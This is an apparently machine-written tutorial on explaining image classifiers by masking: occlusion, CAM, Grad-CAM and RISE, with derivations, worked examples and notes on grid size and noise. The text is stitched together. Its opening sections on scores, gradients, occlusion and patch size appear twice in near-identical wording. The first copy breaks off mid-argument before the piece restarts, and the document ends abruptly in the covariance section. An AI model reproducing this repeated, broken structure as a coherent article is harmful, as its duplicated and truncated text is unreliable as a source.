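# RISE, Score-CAM and explanation by masking: how hiding parts of an input shows which features matter

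## Measuring importance by hiding parts of the input

Explanation by masking methods find which parts of an input a machine-learning model's output depends on. They hide part of the input, run the model again, and use the change in the output to measure the hidden part's importance. Much of the work concerns photographs. *RISE* (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation; Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) runs the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of one picture. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) makes its masks from the network's internal activations. Both methods build on occlusion, which hides one square of the image at a time. Score-CAM also builds on class activation mapping, which computes importance from those activations.

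### Scores, saliency maps and gradients

An image classifier takes an image $x$ and returns one number for each class it can recognise. The classifiers in this literature are mostly convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass the image through successive layers of small learned filters. The last layer gives each class $c$ a logit $z_c$, a real number of any size, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

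$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The target score, $f(x)$, is the output to be explained, usually the probability or the logit of one class. The choice matters because the softmax is nearly flat when one class has a large lead, so a large loss of evidence can barely change the probability. With two classes, reducing a logit lead from 10 to 7 lowers the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.9991. A probability also depends on every other class's logit, so the probability of "zebra" may fall because evidence for zebra has been lost or because evidence for horse has increased.

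A saliency map is an array the size of the image that holds a number for each pixel's importance to the target score. Software usually displays it as a heatmap. There is no agreed definition of importance, and each method defines it in its own way.

Some methods use gradients to measure importance. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed the gradient of the class score with respect to the input image, which gives the rate at which the score would change if each pixel's value changed very slightly. This takes one forward pass (a run of the model from input to output) and one backward pass, which computes derivatives from the output back to the pixels. Masking needs only forward passes, and it measures the effect of a large change, removing the content altogether.

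Gradients and removal can rank the same features in opposite orders. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, regardless of the amounts invested. But if the investor put 10,000 into the first and 100 into the second, removing the first reduces $C$ by 10,500, while removing the second reduces it by only 1,000. The gradient is useful for deciding where to invest one more dollar, and removal is useful for finding how much each investment contributed to the total. The paper also shows that the effect of setting a feature to zero exactly equals the feature's value times the average gradient as that feature moves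 from zero to its actual value, with the other features held fixed, whereas a plain gradient is measured only at the actual value.

The families also differ in the access they need to the model. Gradient methods are white-box, meaning they need the model's weights, activations or gradients. A black-box method uses just the inputs and outputs, so it works on a classifier available only as an online service. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, add that black-box maps from different types of model can be compared, and that an analyst can explain an ensemble without knowing its components.

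### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether a classifier's output depended on the object in a photograph or on the scene around it. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the output at each position.

Occlusion and every later method can be described using a mask and a baseline. A mask $m$ is an array of values from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible) that multiplies the image $x$ pixel by pixel. A baseline $b$ is the content that replaces what is hidden, such as black, grey or a blurred copy of the image. The masked image is $m \odot x + (1-m) \odot b$, where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In occlusion, the mask is 0 inside one square patch and 1 everywhere else.

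1. Run the model on the whole image and note the target score.
2. Cover a patch at the top left with the baseline and run the model again.
3. Subtract the new score from the original score and write the difference at the patch's position.
4. Move the patch by a fixed step, left to right and top to bottom, and repeat until it has crossed the image.

With $m_u$ for the mask that hides the patch centred at position $u$, the importance at $u$ is

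$$S(u) = f(x) - f\big(m_u \odot x + (1-m_u) \odot b\big)$$

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with occlusion, using a patch 64 pixels wide that moved 8 pixels at a time. If the patch stays within the image, an image 224 pixels wide allows 21 positions in each direction, or 441 masked images.

A positive value means that the score fell when the patch covered that place, so the place counts as evidence for the class. A negative value means that the score rose. In *Grad-CAM* (2016), Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues computed such maps for a picture of a cat and a dog, and they suggest that regions with negative values may contain evidence for a competing class. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability of the correct class at each patch position without any subtraction, so low values mark the important places on their maps, which otherwise show the same information. *A Taxonomy and Library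 for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the patch with random pixels instead of grey.

One of Zeiler and Fergus's pictures shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The network's top label remained "Pomeranian" for most positions of the grey square. When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball". They concluded that the model was localising the object rather than relying only on its surroundings. Their figure has only three chosen images, so it doesn't show how often classifiers behave this way.

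Zeiler and Fergus also tracked the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer, and in the other two images it responded to a different part of the picture from the one that most affected the output. In the picture of a car, the feature responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. In the picture with several objects, the feature responded to faces, but the output depended on the dog. Strong activity inside the network is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to what the output depends on, so a method that looks inside the network also has to measure the connection between the two.

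### Patch size and duplicated evidence

The features that occlusion identifies depend on the size of the patch. A small square may cover a dog's eye but leave enough of the face for the model's score to hold, so the eye is rated near zero even though the face as a whole is decisive. A large square removes the face, the collar and some of the lawn together, so the map can't show how much each contributed. Ancona and colleagues occluded one image with grey squares of several sizes and found that the map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. Selvaraju and colleagues tried widths of 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels and preferred 35 because it balanced sharp results with a smooth appearance. That preference concerns how the map looks and doesn't show that 35 pixels comes closest to the scale of the evidence the model uses. In a photograph with one near animal and one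 distant one, no single width would suit both.

The other weakness is worse, I think it fair to say, because no choice of width removes it in general.

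## Measuring importance by hiding parts of the input

Explanation by masking is a family of methods for finding which parts of an input a machine-learning model's output depends on. An analyst hides part of the input, runs the model again, and measures the hidden part's importance by the change in the output. Much of this work concerns photographs. *RISE* (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation; Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) runs the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of one picture. *Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) takes its masks from the internal activity of the network being explained. Both methods build on occlusion, which hides one square of the image at a time. Score-CAM also builds on class activation mapping, which estimates importance from the network's internal activity.

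### Scores, saliency maps and gradients

An image classifier takes an image $x$ and returns one number for each class it can recognise. The classifiers in this literature are mostly convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass the image through successive layers of small learned filters. The last layer gives each class $c$ a logit $z_c$, a real number of any size, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

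$$p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The target score, $f(x)$, is the output to be explained, usually the probability or the logit of one class. The choice matters because the softmax is nearly flat when one class's logit is far ahead. With two classes, a logit lead of 10 gives a probability of 0.99995 and a lead of 7 gives 0.9991, so a large loss of evidence can barely change the probability. A probability also depends on every other class's logit, so the probability of "zebra" may fall because zebra evidence has gone or because something horse-like has appeared.

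A saliency map is an array the size of the image, with a number for each pixel's importance to the target score. Software usually displays it as a heatmap. Importance has no agreed definition, and each method uses its own.

One family of methods uses gradients to measure importance. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the gradient of the class score with respect to the input image, which gives the rate at which the score changes when each pixel's value changes very slightly. This takes one forward pass (a run of the model from input to output) and one backward pass, which computes derivatives from the output back to the pixels. Masking needs only forward passes, and it measures the effect of removing part of the image entirely rather than changing it slightly.

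Gradients and removal can rank the same features in opposite orders. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for $x_1$ and 10 for $x_2$, regardless of the amounts. If the investor put 10,000 into $x_1$ and 100 into $x_2$, removing $x_1$ lowers $C$ by 10,500 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 1,000. The gradient is useful for deciding where to invest another dollar, while removal shows how much each investment contributed to the total. The paper also shows that the effect of setting a feature to zero exactly equals the feature's value times the average gradient as that feature moves from zero to its actual value with everything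 else fixed, whereas a plain gradient is measured only at the actual value.

Gradient methods are white-box because they need the model's weights, activations or gradients. A black-box method uses only inputs and outputs, so it works on a classifier available only as an online service. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, add that black-box maps can be compared across different types of model, and that an analyst can explain an ensemble without knowing its components.

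### Occlusion

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier's output depended on the object in a photograph or on the scene around it. They slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded the output at each position.

Their procedure is easiest to write down with a mask and a baseline. A mask $m$ is an array of values from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible) that multiplies the image pixel by pixel. A baseline $b$ is whatever stands in for the hidden content, such as black, grey or a blurred copy of the image. The masked image is then $m \odot x + (1-m) \odot b$, where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. In occlusion the mask is 0 inside one square patch and 1 everywhere else. The steps are these:

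1. Run the model on the whole image and note the target score.
2. Cover a patch at the top left with the baseline and run the model again.
3. Subtract the new score from the original score and write the difference at the patch's position.
4. Move the patch by a fixed step, left to right and top to bottom, and repeat until it has crossed the image.

With $m_u$ for the mask that hides the patch centred at position $u$, the importance at $u$ is

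$$S(u) = f(x) - f\big(m_u \odot x + (1-m_u) \odot b\big)$$

Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with occlusion, using a patch 64 pixels wide that moved 8 pixels at a time. On an image 224 pixels wide, that allows 21 positions in each direction, or 441 masked images, if the patch never overhangs the edge.

A positive value means that the score fell when the patch covered that place, so the place counts as evidence for the class. A negative value means that the score rose. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues computed such maps for a picture of a cat and a dog in *Grad-CAM* (2016), and suggest that negative regions may contain evidence for a competing class. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability of the correct class at each patch position without any subtraction, so their maps give the same information but low values mark the important places. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned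 Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the patch with random pixels instead of grey.

One of Zeiler and Fergus's pictures shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The network's top label remained "Pomeranian" for most positions of the grey square. When the square covered the dog's face and left the ball in view, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball". Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the model was localising the object in the scene. Their figure has only three images, so it doesn't show how often classifiers behave this way.

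Zeiler and Fergus also tracked the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer. In one of the remaining two images, a picture of a car, that feature responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. In the other, which showed several objects, the strongest feature responded to faces, but the output depended on the dog. Strong activity inside a network is therefore a poor guide on its own to what the output depends on, which matters for any method that measures importance from inside the network.

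### Patch size and duplicated evidence

An occlusion map depends on the size of the patch. Covering a dog's eye with a small square may barely change the model's score because enough of the face is still visible. The eye then gets an importance near zero, even though the face as a whole is decisive. A large square removes the face, the collar and some of the lawn together, so the change in score doesn't show how much each contributed. Ancona and colleagues occluded one image with grey squares of several sizes and found that the map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. Selvaraju and colleagues tried widths of 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels and preferred 35 as a good trade-off between sharp results and a smooth appearance. That preference is based on how the map looks and gives no reason to think that 35 pixels comes closest to the scale of the evidence the model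 uses. In a photograph with one near animal and one distant one, no single width would suit both.

Duplicated evidence is a deeper problem, because changing the width does not generally fix it. Gu and Tresp give a toy classifier with three features, each 0 or 1, whose output is $\max(x_1, x_2, x_3)$. For the input (1, 1, 0), the output is 1. Removing any one feature leaves the output at 1, because at least one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ remains. All three features therefore score zero, even though $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the only reason the output is 1.

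Gu and Tresp found the same pattern in real networks. They made three altered copies of a photograph of two zebras, one without a head and two without part of a body, and ran five well-known CNNs on them. The probability of "zebra" hardly changed. The largest fall was 0.0094, in DenseNet when the head was missing, and a different cut raised the same network's probability by 0.0095. A map built from such small differences would be nearly blank, and any remaining contrast could mislead. On a picture of a tiger, their maps marked the grass as relevant. They made these maps with prediction difference analysis, a relative of occlusion that averages over plausible contents for the patch. They suggest that the tiger's features duplicated one another, so removing part of the tiger lowered the score only slightly and the small drops from removing background stood out. Using logits instead of probabilities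 did not always help, notably in Inception V3 and ResNet, and a black-box user may not have access to logits.

Gradients have the same problem. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a small network with two inputs, both at 1, either of which is enough to produce the full output. Setting just one of them to zero doesn't change the output, and the gradient is also zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the usual remedy for gradients is to average them along a path from a baseline to the actual input. In this example, both inputs then rise together from zero, passing through a range where each still affects the output.

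The corresponding remedy for masking is to hide several parts of the input at once, but the choice of parts matters. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) reports a test in which either of two patches alone gives the full output, so a good method should credit both. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the output, tended to select one patch and omit the other. Gu and Tresp reverse occlusion by cropping the input to one patch, enlarging it to full size and running the model on it alone. They then calculate each feature's share from those runs. In the toy example, this gives the correct shares of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

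But testing features alone can also fail. Suppose a model outputs $\min(x_1, x_2)$, ignoring $x_3$, and all three features are 1. Each feature alone gives an output of 0, so the test cannot distinguish $x_3$ from the two that matter. Occlusion correctly scores the three features 1, 1 and 0. Photographs presumably contain both duplicated evidence and evidence that is useful only in combination, which is a reason to hide many different combinations of regions.

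### Activation maps, CAM and Grad-CAM

Candidate regions can also come from a CNN's layers. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of two-dimensional arrays, one per channel. The array for channel $k$, written $A^k$, is called an activation map, and its large values mark where the image contains the pattern that channel responds to. In the last convolutional layer of VGG16, a CNN common in these experiments, each map is only 14 by 14 cells, so each cell represents a broad area of the image.

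Class activation mapping (CAM), by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, combines these maps into a saliency map for one class. It applies to networks that average each map of the last convolutional layer to a single number and then compute every logit as a weighted sum of those averages. If $w_k^c$ is the weight from channel $k$ to class $c$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in a map, then, leaving out a constant bias term,

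$$z_c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

The inner sum on the right, $M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$, is the class activation map. Its average over all cells is exactly the logit, and enlarging it to the size of the image gives the saliency map. Because CAM requires a particular architecture, Zhou and colleagues could use it on VGG and similar networks only after removing the layers that followed the last convolutions, adding new ones and retraining, which usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. The map then explains the rebuilt network, which may rely on different features from the original.

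Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, needs no rebuilding. It replaces the weight $w_k^c$ by the average gradient of the class's logit with respect to the activation map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only regions that count in favour of the class remain. On a network of the kind CAM requires, $\alpha_k^c$ equals $w_k^c$ up to a constant factor. On other networks, it is a linear approximation to the computation after the chosen layer, and CAM's exact sum no longer holds. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. It is still in use. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) applies both Grad-CAM and Score-CAM to CNNs and compares the maps with records of where people looked.

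Selvaraju and colleagues checked Grad-CAM against occlusion, reasoning that occlusion measures the model's behaviour directly. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with the occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, a refinement of the pixel gradient. Grad-CAM's correlation was the highest of the three but still weak, so Grad-CAM and occlusion often rank the importance of regions differently. Since occlusion misses duplicated evidence and depends on its patch size, this difference is not by itself evidence against Grad-CAM.

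RISE and Score-CAM keep occlusion's direct measurement but replace its single square patch with better masks. In RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues draw the masks at random, each hiding many regions together, which keeps the method black-box. In Score-CAM, Wang and colleagues enlarge the network's activation maps and use those as masks, which requires access to the activations but not to gradients.

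## How RISE builds a map from random masks

Each of RISE's random masks hides about half of the image. A pixel gets a high value if the target score was high, on average, when that pixel was visible.

### From the definition to a weighted sum of masks

Let $M$ be a random mask whose values are all either 0 or 1. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of pixel $u$ as the expected target score given that $u$ is visible:

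$$S(u) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M) \,\big|\, M(u) = 1\big]$$

This is the average score over all the masks that leave $u$ visible, weighted by how likely each mask is. The formula has no separate term for the baseline because multiplying by the mask sets hidden pixels to zero. Zero usually doesn't mean black, because RISE applies the mask after preprocessing, as Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021) point out in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*. For the network they tested, preprocessing subtracts a fixed average colour, so a hidden pixel takes on that colour.

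There are finitely many masks, so the expectation is a sum over every possible mask $m$:

$$S(u) = \sum_m f(x \odot m)\, P[M = m \mid M(u) = 1]$$

By the definition of conditional probability, this equals

$$S(u) = \frac{1}{P[M(u)=1]} \sum_m f(x \odot m)\, P[M = m,\, M(u) = 1]$$

The joint probability inside the sum is zero for any mask that hides $u$. For a mask that leaves $u$ visible, it is just the probability of drawing that mask. Since $m(u)$ is 0 when the mask hides $u$ and 1 when it doesn't, a single expression covers both cases:

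$$P[M = m,\, M(u) = 1] = m(u)\, P[M = m]$$

The average of a variable that can only be 0 or 1 equals its probability of being 1, so $P[M(u)=1] = \mathbb{E}[M(u)]$. Substituting both results gives

$$S(u) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M(u)]} \sum_m f(x \odot m)\, m(u)\, P[M = m]$$

Neither the score $f(x \odot m)$ nor the probability $P[M=m]$ depends on the pixel $u$, so the model only needs to run once per mask to cover every pixel. The map is a sum of masks, each multiplied by its probability and by the score it produced. Petsiuk and colleagues explain on their code page that masks preserving important parts of the image get higher scores, and therefore higher weights in the sum.

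The sum has far too many terms to compute. RISE replaces it with a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over random samples. It draws $N$ masks, $M_1$ to $M_N$, from the same distribution. Likely masks turn up more often in the sample, so the probability no longer needs to appear in the formula:

$$S(u) \approx \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M(u)] \cdot N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(u)$$

If every pixel is visible with the same probability $p$, the divisor is $pN$ everywhere and affects only the scale of the map. Some implementations divide by $N$ alone, including Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise*, part of the TorchRay library of explanation methods. With $p = 0.5$, this halves the map's values but doesn't change the ranking of the pixels.

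The TorchRay code also produces a map for every class from one set of runs. A classifier returns scores for all its classes in every run, so the code only has to multiply the same masks by each class's scores.

### An image with four cells

To see what the definition measures, suppose that an image has four cells, where A contains a dog's muzzle, B and C its two ears, and D the lawn. Each cell is visible with probability 0.5. The target score is 0.9 if A and at least one of B and C are visible, and 0.1 otherwise. There are only 16 possible masks, all equally likely, so we can calculate the exact values without sampling.

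When A is visible, the score is 0.9 unless both B and C are hidden, which happens a quarter of the time. A's value is therefore

$$S(A) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$$

When B is visible, the score depends only on whether A is visible too, and the same holds for C:

$$S(B) = S(C) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

D has no effect, so its value is the average score over all masks. Three masks in eight leave A visible together with at least one of B and C, which gives

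$$S(D) = 0.375 \times 0.9 + 0.625 \times 0.1 = 0.4$$

The weighted sum of masks gives the same numbers. Eight masks leave A visible. Six of them score 0.9 and two score 0.1, for a total of 5.6. Each mask has probability 1/16, so the weighted sum is 0.35. Dividing by 0.5, the probability that A is visible, gives 0.7.

The table compares these values with two simpler tests: hiding one cell from the full image, and showing one cell with everything else hidden.

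| Cell | RISE value | Drop in score when only this cell is hidden | Score when only this cell is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |

Hiding one cell at a time finds A but misses B and C, because either one can substitute for the other. Showing one cell at a time finds nothing, because no cell is enough by itself. RISE ranks all four cells correctly and gives B and C equal values.

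D is irrelevant, but it gets 0.4 rather than zero because the average run scores 0.4 whether or not D is visible. The relevance of A, B and C shows in how far their values exceed that average, not in the absolute size of the values.

### How RISE draws a mask

The four-cell example treats each cell as a unit that is either fully visible or fully hidden. For a real photograph, RISE has to decide what the units are. Drawing each pixel independently would fit the definition, but Petsiuk and colleagues build each mask from a coarse grid instead. With their settings, a 7 by 7 grid and an image 224 pixels wide and high, the procedure is as follows:

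1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, making each cell 1 (visible) with probability $p$, independently of the others.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between neighbouring cells gradually. Each cell becomes 32 pixels wide, and the enlarged mask is one cell wider and higher than the image.
3. Cut a 224 by 224 window out of the enlarged mask, starting at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction.
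4. Multiply the image by this mask, run the model, and add the mask to the running total, multiplied by the target score.

RISE uses a coarse grid for two reasons. Petsiuk and colleagues say that masking pixels independently can have adversarial effects, where slight changes in pixel values cause large changes in the model's score. The map would then reflect the model's reaction to speckle as well as to missing content. They also point out that independent pixels allow $2^{224 \times 224}$ different masks, and that a larger set of possible masks requires more samples for a good estimate. A 7 by 7 grid allows $2^{49}$ masks, about 563 trillion, before shifting.

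The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the error of a random average depends on the number of samples and how much they vary, not directly on how many masks are possible. Large cells do help, though, because a cell 32 pixels wide can hide an eye or an ear. Hiding one pixel out of 50,176 barely changes the score, and that effect would be lost in the variation from the other pixels.

Bilinear interpolation avoids sharp edges in the masked image, which the model might otherwise respond to as if they were part of the picture. It also makes the final map smooth, since a sum of smooth masks is smooth. However, it leaves most pixels near the border of a cell partly dimmed, with mask values such as 0.3 or 0.8, instead of fully visible or hidden.

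This changes what the formula computes. The derivation assumed that $m(u)$ is always 0 or 1. With values in between, the exact quantity behind the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x \odot M)\, M(u)]}{\mathbb{E}[M(u)]}$$

This is an average of the scores, with each run weighted by how visible $u$ was. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that it equals the mean prediction with $u$ included, but only if one ignores the enlargement step. The divisor is still $p$ with enlargement, because each interpolated value is an average of neighbouring grid cells and every cell has mean $p$.

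Petsiuk and colleagues say that the random shift allows more flexible masking. Without it, the boundaries between cells would fall in the same places in every mask. Each mask, and any weighted sum of the masks, would be an enlargement of 49 numbers, so the map could contain only 49 independent values. With the shift, a boundary can fall on either side of a given pixel, and the sum can show differences within what would otherwise be one cell. Cell size still affects the map, because every run hides regions about 32 pixels wide.

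### The settings and their effects

Petsiuk and colleagues used $p = 0.5$ throughout, with 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, a deeper CNN. They chose both mask counts empirically. Brunke and colleagues remark that the RISE paper doesn't explain its choice of parameters, and it gives no reason for using a 7 by 7 grid or making half the cells visible.

The settings have nevertheless become defaults. TorchRay uses 8,000 masks, a 7 by 7 grid and $p = 0.5$. Xplique, an explanation library from DEEL, uses 4,000 masks with the same grid and probability. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid to explain models that detect manufacturing defects. A grid that works for a photograph of a dog may not work for a scratch a few pixels wide, so users with other kinds of images have good reason to try several grid sizes.

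A finer grid can show more detail, but it also makes the map noisier. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, found that grids with fewer than about 6 cells per side gave maps that settled quickly but were coarse. Part of the coarseness comes from the interpolation, since larger cells have wider blurred borders. Grids with more than 12 cells per side gave noisy maps unless he used over 10,000 masks. Small cells also make it less likely that one mask leaves a whole feature visible. At $p = 0.5$, a feature that fills 4 cells is completely visible in one mask out of 16, and a feature that fills 16 cells in one out of 65,536. With 8,000 masks, probably none would show the larger feature whole, and the map would depend on the model's response to fragments of it.

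Finer grids are useful when a photograph contains several objects of the same class. Brunke and colleagues compared grids with 3, 4, 5 and 7 cells per side on two photographs, explaining one for the class "Yorkshire terrier" and the other for "pug". With finer grids, the maps had more distinct peaks on the individual dogs. Agreement between repeated runs improved with finer grids on one photograph but worsened on the other, so these examples don't give a general rule for choosing the grid size.

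The probability $p$ determines which combinations the model gets to respond to. In the four-cell example, the lead of B over the irrelevant D works out as

$$S(B) - S(D) = 0.8\, p\,(1-p)^2$$

The lead contains $(1-p)^2$ because B matters only when C is hidden, which has probability $1-p$, and because D's value, which we subtract, includes masks that hide B, which also has probability $1-p$. At $p = 0.5$ the lead is 0.1. At $p = 0.9$, when most masks hide one cell or none, it is only 0.007, and RISE is little better than occlusion at detecting B and C. The lead is greatest at $p = 1/3$, where it is about 0.12. So $p = 0.5$ is a reasonable choice for this example, but a model with more copies of the same evidence would need masks that hide more cells to reveal any one copy, and a model that needs many parts together would need masks that hide fewer.

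A separate problem at very low values of $p$ is that some masks hide the whole image. Sakowicz notes that a grid of all zeros or all ones gives no information about where the evidence is, and that such grids become a concern when $p$ is below $1/s^2$ or above $1 - 1/s^2$, where $s$ is the number of cells per side. On a 7 by 7 grid with $p = 1/49$, about 36% of masks would be entirely black, while at $p = 0.5$ the chance is negligible. Sakowicz proposes a generator that always leaves the image partly visible.

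Brunke and colleagues found that a lower $p$ could also make the maps more repeatable. On a photograph of goldfish, three independent sets of 32,768 masks gave visibly different maps at $p = 0.5$ but maps that agreed at $p = 0.1$. TorchRay's documentation describes $p$ as the probability that a cell is hidden, but its code makes a cell visible with probability $p$. This makes no difference at the default of 0.5, but someone repeating the test in TorchRay at $p = 0.1$ would hide about 90% of the cells, not the 10% that the documentation implies.

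The cells need not be square. Sakowicz replaced the grid with random Voronoi meshes, which divide the image into irregular polygons, each containing the points nearest to one randomly placed seed. He then blurred the edges in a separate step. He expected irregular shapes to fit an object's outline better, especially when the cells were large. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, the new meshes modestly improved results at every setting in a test that removes or restores pixels in order of importance. They helped to locate the labelled object only when the cells were large, so the shape of the cells seems to matter less than their size.

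### Sheep, birds and captions

Petsiuk and colleagues used the maps to investigate surprising outputs. For one photograph of several sheep, a ResNet50 network gave "sheep" a score of 26% and "cow" 17%. The map for "sheep" marked the white sheep, while the map for "cow" marked the one black sheep. The network had apparently misidentified the black sheep as a cow.

The class scores alone could not have shown this, because a score of 17% for "cow" might equally have come from the pasture or from some feature that all the sheep shared. RISE can compute both maps from the same masked images, so the maps differ because the two scores responded differently when different animals were visible. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that black sheep may have been scarce in the training data. This is plausible, but the map shows only which part of the image contributed to the "cow" score. Checking the cause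 would require looking at the training data, or changing the colour of the sheep and running the model again.

In their other example, the same kind of network scored a photograph of two birds 100% for "bird" and 39% for "person". These scores add up to more than 100%, so the network must score each class separately instead of using a single softmax. This makes the maps easier to interpret, because a rise in the score for "person" doesn't have to come from a fall in the score for "bird". The map for "person" showed that most of the evidence came from the bird on the left.

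Comparing colours between two such maps can mislead. Brunke and colleagues, for example, rescale every map to run from 0 to 1 before displaying it, so the brightest spot looks equally bright whether the score there rose by half or by a hundredth. A vivid patch on the map for "person" shows that the patch mattered more for that class than the rest of the image, but not whether it mattered much.

RISE requires only that the model return a number for each masked image, and the number need not be a class score. Petsiuk and colleagues also applied it to a captioning model, which writes a description of an image one word at a time. For the word $w_k$, the target score is the probability that the model gives to that word after the words before it:

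$$f(x, w_k) = P[w_k \mid x, w_1, \ldots, w_{k-1}]$$

To explain a word in a caption, RISE keeps the preceding words fixed, masks the image thousands of times, and records the word's probability each time. The map is again the sum of the masks, weighted by these probabilities. The RISE paper gives the example of a street scene that the model captioned "A horse and carriage on a city street," with one map for "horse" and another for "carriage." It also includes a map for "white" as the first word of a sentence, to show that the analyst can ask about any text, not only the model's own caption.

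The RISE paper compares its approach with an earlier captioning method that gave the model features from small patches of the image. It argues that random masks depend less on the size of the object and capture more of its surroundings. One photograph can illustrate that claim but not establish it. Unlike an image class, a word in a caption can be likely because of the words before it, without any help from the picture. After "a city", the word "street" might get a high probability even with most of the image hidden. The map for "street" would then be nearly flat, which would be correct, but rescaling the colours could make small random differences look like evidence.

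### Noise in the background

Petsiuk and colleagues show some failures in their appendix. In two of these, RISE marks the important features but also scatters patches of high importance across the background. They attribute this partly to the Monte Carlo approximation, since the method uses only a small subset of the possible masks. In the main text, they say the noise is worst when objects vary in size.

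In the four-cell example, the ear (B) has a true lead of 0.1 over the lawn (D), but with only 100 random masks, the estimate of that lead has a standard error of about 0.08, so the lawn would score higher in a fair number of samples. Some of this noise doesn't depend on the image's content. It arises because the formula divides by $pN$, the number of times a pixel should be visible on average, rather than the number of times it actually was. If a model returned 0.9 for every input, the exact map would be flat, but the estimated map would be uneven because chance would leave some pixels visible more often than others.

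Petsiuk and colleagues don't explain why varied object sizes should make the noise worse. One likely reason is that RISE uses the same grid for objects of every size, just as occlusion uses the same patch. Large cells spread a small animal's importance into the background, while small cells divide a large animal into many pieces whose individual effects are small and take more masks to measure. RISE reduces the problem by hiding neighbouring cells together in some runs and separately in others.

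A bright patch in the background may therefore be noise, or the model may really use the background, as a classifier might use grass to recognise cows. Computing the map again with a new set of masks helps to tell these apart, because patches caused by noise move from one map to the next while those caused by a real dependence stay in place. Brunke and colleagues compared maps from three independent sets of masks for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. By their threshold for agreement, the maps matched for only 389 photographs, even with 32,768 masks per set.

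## What a RISE score estimates

In the four-cell example, the lawn has no effect on the model but still gets a RISE score of 0.4, which is the average target score over all masks. Every RISE score includes that average, and the rest measures how the target score varies with the pixel's visibility.

### The average score and the covariance

Let $F = f(x \odot M)$ be the target score on a randomly masked image. The covariance of two random quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when high values of one tend to go with high values of the other. The visibility of pixel $u$, $M(u)$, averages $p$, so

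$$\mathrm{Cov}(F, M(u)) = \mathbb{E}[F\,M(u)] - p\,\mathbb{E}[F]$$

The RISE score is $\mathbb{E}[F\,M(u)]$ divided by $p$, which gives

$$S(u) = \mathbb{E}[F] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F, M(u))}{p}$$

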